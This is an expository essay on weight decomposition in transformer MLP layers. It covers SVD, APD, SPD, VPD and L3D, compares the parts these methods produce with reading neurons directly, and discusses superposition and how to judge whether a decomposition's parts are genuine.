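# Splitting the weights of transformer MLP layers into parts: how it is done and how to judge whether the parts are real

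## What it means to split an MLP layer's weights into parts

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the numbers inside a neural network produce its outputs. Most of the stored numbers are weights, the entries of large matrices that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network runs. Weight decomposition, a branch of the field, rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, in the hope that each one, or each small group, does one recognisable job, such as closing brackets or completing an emoticon. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a large share of their weights in their MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.

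### What the layer computes

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the contribution of an MLP layer as

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

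Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector at one token. The Up matrix $W_1$ turns it into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, and adding the bias $b_1$ gives the neurons' pre-activations. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each pre-activation separately, and the Down matrix $W_2$ turns the results back into a vector the size of the residual stream. The MLP layer applies the same weights to each token independently, while the attention layers move information between tokens.

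The original transformer used ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU whose output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix, and the layer could only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

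*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 GELU neurons, so a single Up matrix holds about 2.4 million weights. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the model's weights, excluding the tables that translate between tokens and vectors. Many current models, including Llama 3, use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's output is the product of two numbers computed by two separate matrices. The formula above doesn't describe these layers, which have a third matrix to split.

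### Rank-one pieces

The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is the product $UV^\top$ of a write vector $U$ and a read vector $V$, and its effect on an input $x$ is

$$(UV^\top)\,x = (V\cdot x)\,U .$$

The piece takes the dot product of $x$ with $V$ and scales $U$ by the result, so its output is always a multiple of $U$. In an Up matrix, $V$ is a direction in the residual stream and $U$ lists how strongly the piece pushes each neuron. In a Down matrix, $V$ is a pattern over neurons and $U$ is a direction in the residual stream. Such a piece of a single weight matrix is usually called a subcomponent.

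Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. Reading a layer neuron by neuron splits the Up matrix this way. For neuron 12, $V$ is the twelfth row of the matrix, and $U$ is zero everywhere except for a 1 in the twelfth place. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but reject it because it is longer than necessary and its parts mix unrelated roles.

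So there is more than one way to split a matrix, and the requirement that the pieces add up to the original does nothing to choose between them. The smallest example is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

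The first sum uses pieces along the two axes, the second uses pieces along the two diagonals, and both are exact. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would also work, as would three directions spaced 120 degrees apart with each piece scaled by two thirds. A matrix with 3,072 rows leaves far more freedom in choosing the directions. Infinitely many arbitrary splits therefore pass the check that the parts sum to the original weights.

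### What is supposed to break the tie

The proposed tie-breaker is the data: which pieces does the network need on which inputs?

If the inputs to the identity matrix in the earlier example always lie on one axis or the other in practice, say $(3,0)$ or $(0,2)$, the axis split is better because it needs only one piece per input, while the diagonal split needs two. For $(3,0)$, the first axis piece contributes $(3,0)$ and the second contributes nothing, so we can delete the second without changing the output. The diagonal pieces contribute $(1.5,\,1.5)$ and $(1.5,\,-1.5)$, and both are needed for the correct output. If the inputs lay along the diagonals, the diagonal split would be better. If they were spread over the whole plane, nearly every input would need both pieces under either split, and it would be sensible to treat the two pieces as one part of rank two. A group of subcomponents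 that make up one mechanism is called a component.

The nonlinear function lets more pieces be deleted without changing the output. Suppose that on some token a ReLU neuron gets −5 from everything else in the layer, and one piece adds 2. The neuron outputs zero with or without the piece, so the piece is dispensable on this token, however well its read vector matches the input. Now suppose another piece adds 4 on the same token. The pre-activation rises to 1 and the neuron fires, but deleting either piece silences it. The two pieces interact at the neuron, because the effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is present.

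Braun and colleagues turned this idea into three requirements: the parts should sum to the network's weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the best solution would be a single part equal to the whole network. Three successive methods (APD, SPD and VPD) aim to meet these requirements in different ways.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) counts a part as unimportant, or not needed, on an input only if one can remove it by any amount, together with any selection of other unimportant parts, without changing the output. A looser rule would accept a fake decomposition that the paper describes. It has a separate part for every text in the training data, built so that this part alone produces the right output on that text, and one leftover part that makes the sum equal the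 original weights exactly. Each text needs only one part, and deleting all the others at once leaves the output unchanged. But this decomposition is a lookup table that anyone could write down without examining the inside of the network. It fails only if one leaves a few of the supposedly unneeded parts fully or partly on, because they then change the output.

All of this assumes that the network is modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues make this assumption and say that without it there would be no separable parts to find. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the papers on all three methods, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he hadn't decided whether there is also one true set of parts (Filan, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*). He suggested that even for a hand-designed toy network, the designer's own account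 may be preferable only because it is shorter and simpler than its rivals. On that view, asking whether the parts are real means something like asking whether a shorter description works as well under every removal, which can at least be tested.

### Superposition, and why neurons fell out of favour

Neurons seem like the natural parts of an MLP layer because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the layer computes, whereas the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes, as long as the matrices on either side are adjusted to match. But researchers came to regard single neurons as mostly unreadable because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things.

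The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons. A feature is some property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a very small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five, with a ReLU at the end. When all the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely present, it represented all five, as five directions in the plane.

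An example with five features shows why rarity helps. If their directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, and only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two further away. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31 readings. Problems arise only when several features are on together, which rarely happens.

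The matrix that turns the two stored numbers back into five has rank two, but the natural way to split it is into five rank-one pieces, one per feature. Because of the bias and the ReLU, each piece matters only when its own feature is present. This is why SPD and VPD allow more pieces than the rank of the matrix. For the same reason, an MLP layer might hold many more mechanisms than neurons, each spread thinly over neurons that other mechanisms also use.

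It is less certain how much of this carries over to real language models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a more realistic test, using a sparse MLP layer of 8,192 neurons whose features came from training on ordinary text. A dense layer with an eighth as many neurons learned to imitate it with a normalised squared error of 0.078. So a wide, sparse computation very nearly fits into a narrow layer, at least when the layer is trained for that purpose. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Superposition is only one theory of the polysemanticity that people observe, a distinction made in the title of a LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

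Two 2026 papers somewhat weaken the observation itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons at their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as learned features, though less so over their whole range. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces some behaviours to a few neurons but leaves many prompts unexplained.

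### Splitting activations instead

Most attempts to find better units than neurons have split the activations, the vectors that flow through the network, rather than the weights. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP layer, trained to produce the layer's output from its input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the activation-based approach to studying a program through its runtime variables without reading its source code, and adds that bigger sparse autoencoders keep yielding finer features and don't settle on a final set. A transcoder has weights of its own, so it may compute the output differently from the original layer. There is evidence for this in the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, where the features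 that matched single neurons had a stable counterpart in the original layer, while the others varied more between training runs. A weight decomposition avoids this particular problem, because any combination of its parts is a possible setting of the original network's own matrices. This advantage is real but limited, since the diagonal split of the identity matrix also stays inside the original architecture.

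### Where an odd reading can come from

After an MLP layer is decomposed, nearly every part may seem to interact with nearly every other. Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar in layer 1, the second of four, where their measurement showed particularly many interactions. They took this as a possible further sign that their decomposition of that layer was "somewhat pathological". They may well be right, but the measurement alone doesn't show it, because a result like this has three possible sources.

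Interaction between parts may come from the model itself. Separating unrelated computations is useful in a network, since looking up the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and summing over the months of the year would interfere with each other if they mixed. This doesn't apply to some parts, such as one that is active on almost every token and lowers the pre-activations of a thousand neurons by 3. That part increases the input every other part must supply to activate those neurons, so it interacts with all of them, and a correct decomposition should show this.

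Parts can also seem entangled because of how the weights were split. If each output of the identity matrix feeds a ReLU neuron and the inputs lie on the axes as before, each part of the axis split drives only its own neuron. Under the diagonal split, both parts write to both neurons on every input, so they seem entangled even though the network is the same.

The fault may also lie in the measure. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 10, and two parts add 2 and 3 to it on the same token. The output is 15, and deleting either part lowers it by exactly what that part added, because ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged. The parts don't interact, but a measure that counts how often two parts push the same neuron at the same time will still count this pair. The interaction matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues used works roughly this way. They call it crude and note that it leaves out how much an interaction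 affects the model's output.

These explanations predict different things. If the entanglement belongs to the model, it should remain when the decomposition is rerun from another random start, and under a better measure. If it came from an unlucky split, it should change or vanish under a better split, although a flaw in how the decomposition is trained could appear in every run and look like a property of the model. A measurement error can survive any number of new decompositions, and goes away only when someone removes the parts and checks the effect on the output.

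## Deciding whether to decompose or to read the neurons directly

A learned decomposition needs a second training run, which can introduce artifacts into the parts. Neurons are already in the model, so reading them directly avoids this risk. If they are readable enough to answer the question, a decomposition adds work and risk for little benefit. Several studies from 2026 make reading the neurons worth trying first, though a few years ago most interpretability researchers would have dismissed this option because so many neurons looked polysemantic.

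Reading a neuron means working out what makes it fire and what it adds to the residual stream when it does. In an ungated layer, the neuron's row of the Up matrix determines when it fires, and its column of the Down matrix determines what it adds. The column is fixed, so a neuron can only add multiples of one vector. Gated neurons are harder to read because two matrices feed each one. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active gated neuron responds mostly to one direction when its activation is positive and to another, nearly perpendicular one when it is negative, so they count it as two units. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes four cases, because the neuron multiplies two numbers and each can be positive or negative. The cases sometimes have quite different functions, and anyone who looks only at the largest positive activations will miss some of them.

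### The recent case for neurons

The belief that neurons are tangled comes largely from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the cause was faults in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools, rather than superposition. With ordinary architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger networks divided among neurons for specific kinds of car.

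The essay's evidence on language models is looser. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata accepts that these percentages depend on what counts as related and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop can see the link, but someone who saw only the final version could reasonably call it polysemantic.

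Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped its firings into modes, each with its own computational role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

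They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, measured against random text. That test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a harder test, they simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

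Good scores can also come from the labelling procedure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights often score about as well as those trained on real ones. The random-direction baselines in Tigges and colleagues' work on modes are a suitable control for this problem. If arbitrary directions in the space of neuron activations have equally few modes, the low count comes from the method. Anyone who repeats the analysis on another model should run this control again.

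A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in a context about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to the output, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

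Because the figure counts only concepts that a neuron serves at once, it doesn't measure how often a neuron serves one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. A neuron like that is a good candidate for splitting. The figure also depends on the J-lens, a tool that reads concepts from a layer's activations using the average effect of small changes to them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt this average, and they offer an improved version. The count would be worth repeating with the improved version.

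Neurons also do well at explaining particular behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit, or small set of units, that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs after openings like "The secretaries near the cars". They replaced the activation of every neuron outside a candidate circuit $C$ with its average and computed

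$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged out. A perfect circuit scores 1. About 200 neurons came close to this, and averaging out those 200 alone removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no sparser or more faithful. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the layer's output, after the Down matrix, which give circuits about 100 times larger.

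### How far the neuron results reach

The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. Within each family of dense models (those without experts), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 items, even if each item is clear. This is a serious objection to using neurons to explain everything a model does on a token, but a weaker one to using them to explain a single behaviour, where a few hundred may be enough.

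The same post points out that Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token. If one counts its neurons too, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of the expert neurons alone. The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and sorting the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm gave almost the same selectivity. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

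The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of what neurons do should predict behaviour in novel situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The worry also applies to weight decompositions, which likewise learn which parts matter from a sample of text, but it is a good reason not to take "one main job" as a claim about every possible input.

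Neurons in some dense models also score badly on interpretability. In *Sparse Transformer*, an automated test of 100 neurons gave 0.866 for a model trained to use few neurons at a time and 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 0.5. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, were a worse basis than the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. AlexNet may have an architectural problem like the one Cammarata describes in InceptionV1. Whatever the cause, readable neurons in a large recent model are weak evidence that neurons in a small or old one are readable.

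### Reading single weights

An even smaller unit is the single entry of a weight matrix. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied models whose training forced most weights to zero, with dense models for comparison. They deleted one weight at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python rule $f$ describing those tokens. They then deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule held, and measured

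$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

$\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule holds. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it covered no more than half of all tokens. For example, one weight in a model of Python code matters at the keywords "import" and "from".

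| Model | Weights whose rule passes on the text it came from | Weights whose rule passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, about 99% of weights zero | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Short stories, about 98% of weights zero | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Short stories, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, almost every apparent success disappears on fresh text, and labels for other kinds of parts could fail the same way. The success rates are probably too low, because the rules can only describe nearby tokens and can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person". Still, single weights look like a poor unit for explaining dense models. This isn't evidence against neurons, because a row of 768 weights can have a clear function even if no single weight in it does. Sparse training doesn't help much with explaining an existing dense model, because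 it produces a different model.

### What a decomposition could add

Attention layers have no MLP neurons, so reading neurons leaves out how the model moves information between tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention subcomponents typically span several attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, so single heads may be a poor substitute for neurons. Their method splits attention and MLP matrices in the same way, so one set of parts can describe a circuit that runs through both. They also used these parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

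Even in an MLP layer with no superposition, a mechanism may involve several neurons, so the layer's parts may not line up with its neurons. Suppose one feature pushes two neurons up, and another pushes the first up and the second down. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, and there are no more features than neurons. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one way neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

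Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a possible real case. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, while transcoder features that mix two to four neurons isolate red. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these finer features. A weight decomposition could help settle this, because its parts have to add up to the model's own matrices.

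In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who worked on VPD, doubts that MLP neurons hold anything in superposition. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, and argues that having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer alive MLP subcomponents than there are neurons, whereas a layer with more mechanisms than neurons should yield more subcomponents than neurons. This is decent evidence if VPD found nearly all the mechanisms, but a method that rewards using few parts could have missed or merged some. If a decomposition can reproduce the layer with fewer parts than neurons, its shorter description is a reason to prefer it to reading the neurons directly.

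### Choosing for a given model and question

Neurons are the better starting point for a question about one behaviour in a large, recent model, especially if the behaviour depends on late layers and strong activations. They may also be enough for practical monitoring. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

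Decomposing the weights is more useful than reading neurons directly when the question involves attention, or when the relevant neurons remain unreadable after a serious attempt. It may also be more useful in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 4B, features matching single neurons account for almost none of the transcoder activity in early layers but over half by the middle of the model. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic.

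Anyone who decomposes an MLP layer should still run the neurons as a baseline. This is easy to set up, because the neurons already split the weights into rank-one pieces that add up exactly. For gated layers, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating positive and negative activations as separate units and keeping about the 64 strongest on each token. Deleting the rest damages the model badly, but when they trained one linear map to correct the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders. It makes sense to report the baseline with and without this map, since the map requires a little extra training.

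The neurons and the subcomponents should also be tested with the same kind of removal. Tigges and colleagues zeroed all the weak activations together, while VPD requires the output to be preserved under partial removals in the most harmful combination, so their neuron count and VPD's subcomponent count aren't comparable. A decomposition of an MLP layer should need fewer parts per token than the neurons do, or have parts that are easier to describe, when both are compared at equal damage to the output, on the same text and with the same labelling procedure. If neither is true, the neurons are the better account of that layer.

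## Choosing a decomposition method

If reading the neurons doesn't answer the question, the next step is to choose a method for splitting the weights. Infinitely many splits sum exactly to the original matrix, so a method is mostly a rule for choosing among them. VPD is the sensible default for the MLP layers of a small transformer, because it tests the parts during training with the hardest kinds of removal. But it takes a lot of compute and did badly in a 2026 comparison on larger models, so other methods are better for some purposes.

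### Singular value decomposition

The cheapest option is singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra. It writes a matrix as

$$W=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i v_i^\top ,$$

where the read vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, the write vectors $u_i$ are too, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ is the strength of each piece. SVD needs no data and no training. It produces at most as many pieces as the matrix's smaller dimension, so at most 768 for a matrix of 768 by 3,072.

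Treating the SVD pieces as mechanisms assumes that mechanisms read from perpendicular directions and write to perpendicular directions. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. Both singular values of the 2-by-2 identity matrix are 1, so SVD doesn't determine whether to split it along the axes or the diagonals. Braun and colleagues point out that SVD also fails on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, because it can find only two parts.

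Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, brought in data at a second stage. They applied SVD to the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, kept the pieces fixed, and learned a number from 0 to 1 for how much a given task needs each piece. The training penalised large numbers and also penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the reduced model's. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.)

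On a task where the model must name the person who receives something, switching off 91% of the pieces lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. On a pronoun task, switching off 97% lowered it from 77% to 75%. Results were worse on the third task, predicting a number larger than an earlier one, where the exact-match score was 0.33. The learned selection did much better than keeping the pieces with the largest singular values, so a piece's singular value is a poor guide to its importance.

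This method gives each piece a single number for the whole task, so it can't show which pieces matter on a particular token. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the model's subroutines.

### From APD to VPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses the network's behaviour from the start. Braun and colleagues list all the network's weights as one long vector $\theta$, and each part $P_c$ is another vector of the same length. A part can therefore have any rank and run through several layers. Training reduces three losses together:

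- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- The minimality loss compares the original output with the output of a network built from only the $k$ parts that seem to matter most.
- The simplicity loss is the sum of $|\lambda|^p$ over the singular values of the active parts' matrices, with $p$ below 1. This pushes most singular values to zero and so lowers the rank.

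Each APD part takes as much memory as the network itself. The model that VPD decomposed has about 28 million weights outside its token tables, so ten thousand APD parts for it would hold 280 billion numbers.

Choosing $k$ caused problems even on toy networks. Researchers have to guess it in advance, and Braun and colleagues applied it to a whole batch of inputs at once. When a batch contained fewer active features than slots, training filled the spare slots by spreading one computation over several parts. With too few slots, a part has to cover more than one computation to reproduce the output.

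APD also relies on gradients to rank the parts. A gradient measures how fast the output changes for a tiny change in the weights, which can be very different from the effect of removing a part. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with scores 10 and 0, and one part supplies the whole 10. The first token's probability is 0.99995. The probability curve is almost flat there, so a gradient-based estimate of the drop from removing the part is about 0.0005. Removing the part actually lowers the probability to 0.5. Braun and colleagues name this kind of saturation as a known weakness of gradient attributions.

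Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) changes all of this except the requirement that the parts sum to the weights. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use rank-one subcomponents instead of full-length vectors. One subcomponent of an MLP matrix in the VPD model takes 3,840 numbers. A small network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts each one's causal importance $g_c$ on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (fully needed). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

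$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and on. The output must stay the same under these random masks, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. Nobody has to guess $k$, although the strength of the penalty now has a similar influence on how many parts are active.

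Random masks can miss harmful combinations. For example, 100 supposedly unneeded pieces might include 50 that each add 1 to some neuron's input and 50 that each subtract 1. Their total is zero when all of them are on or all are off. Under random masks, it is typically within about 3 of zero, which may be too small to affect the model's output much. But keeping the 50 positive pieces and removing the 50 negative ones gives a total of 50. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) searches for such combinations during training. Bushnaq and colleagues also give each matrix a leftover part, equal to the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The masks scale this part too.

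SPD and VPD can't produce a part that spans two matrices or has rank above one, so the user has to group subcomponents into such parts afterwards. The SPD paper leaves this step implicit because the right groups were obvious in its toy networks. The VPD paper provides a clustering method but rarely uses it, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

### Decomposing gradients

A different approach is to drop the sum and decompose the gradients themselves. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, take pairs of inputs and compute how each weight affects the difference $D$ between the two outputs. Their method, L3D, looks for low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them can rebuild any of these gradients:

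$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D .$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ expresses the gradient in terms of the parts, $\Lambda$ keeps only the parts with the largest values, and $V^{\text{out}}$ converts the result back into weights.

A part in L3D is a direction in which to change the weights. It has no natural strength or sign, so one can't delete it from the model the way one can delete a subcomponent. L3D also keeps APD's top-$k$ choice and its dependence on gradients. It worked on several toy networks, but on one attention block of a small model trained on children's stories, 100 parts left a reconstruction error of 40%, though Chrisman and colleagues did little tuning there. They suggest, but didn't test, that fine-tuning along selected directions could remove an unwanted behaviour, which seems the most natural use for such parts.

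### Whether parts have to sum to the weights

APD, SPD and VPD assume weight linearity, meaning that a network's mechanisms are sets of weights that add up to the network's own. A small example shows what this rules out. The matrix $5I$ multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. Suppose the data contain three features, usually one at a time, in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

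It is tempting to give each feature its own part, $5\,v_kv_k^\top$, which turns $v_k$ into $5v_k$ as it should. But

$$v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top+v_3v_3^\top=1.5\,I ,$$

so the three parts sum to $7.5I$. Lowering their strength from 5 to 10/3 corrects the sum, but then the first part turns $v_1$ into only $\tfrac{10}{3}v_1$. The missing $\tfrac53v_1$ comes from the other two parts, because $v_1$ has a dot product of −½ with both of their read vectors. Every feature now needs all three parts, which is worse than splitting the matrix into two perpendicular pieces.

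Using different read vectors doesn't solve the problem. Any rank-one matrix that turns $v_k$ into $5v_k$ has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 5. Traces add, so three such parts have a total trace of 15 and can't sum to $5I$, which has a trace of 10. The problem remains in high dimensions, even though many directions can be almost perpendicular there. If there are twice as many evenly spread features as dimensions, parts of equal strength that sum to the correct matrix each produce only half the correct output for their own feature.

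A defender of weight linearity can reply that the matrix shouldn't be split into three parts, because it does the same thing to all three features and is therefore one mechanism of rank two. Braun and colleagues argue this for linear maps in general. They say a transcoder could divide such a map into ever finer features, while APD should find a single part however many it is allowed. I think this is right for a uniform map like $5I$, which contains no information about the three features. But it means that a weight decomposition can't be used to list the features that pass through a matrix.

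The assumption that mechanisms add up to the weights is more doubtful where several mechanisms feed the same neuron, because removing one can then change how another works. Theorists have designed networks whose superposed circuits do add up to the weights, but whether trained language models are built this way is an open question. A weaker assumption is that, for any selection of mechanisms, some setting of the weights performs only those mechanisms, even if subtracting the others from the original weights doesn't produce that setting. A method that looks only for sums would miss mechanisms that meet only this weaker assumption.

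### How many parts a matrix can hold

One objection to SPD is that it can't split a matrix into more regularly used parts than the matrix's larger dimension, which is 3,072 for the MLP matrices of the VPD model. This would be a serious limit if layers hold many more mechanisms than neurons.

The objection is correct when only linear operations follow the matrix. Suppose that removing a part changes the output only for that part's own feature. Then each part's read vector must have a dot product of zero with every other feature. This is possible only if no feature is a weighted sum of the others, so there can't be more features than the matrix has inputs. If all the parts are always on, the limit is the matrix's smaller dimension, because SVD could replace them with at most that many pieces.

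A nonlinear function after the matrix can remove the limit. Suppose each output of the following matrix feeds a ReLU neuron, and the inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}
+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}
+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On $(0,1)$, the second part activates the first neuron. The third part lowers the second neuron's pre-activation to −1, but that neuron outputs zero with or without it, so the third part can be removed. On $(0,-1)$, the third part is needed and the second can be removed. The 2-by-2 matrix therefore has three parts, although each input needs only one, and the limit no longer holds. A method need not prefer this three-part split, because splitting the matrix into its two columns would also give one part per input.

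This escape works only if the stray contributions land on neurons that stay off. Up matrices can benefit, at least where most neurons are off most of the time. Published decompositions haven't really tested this. In one toy network, APD found 100 parts in a layer with 50 neurons, but that layer's Up matrix has 1,000 inputs, so 100 is well below its larger dimension. In the language model, VPD found fewer alive MLP subcomponents than there are neurons, as Linsefors noted.

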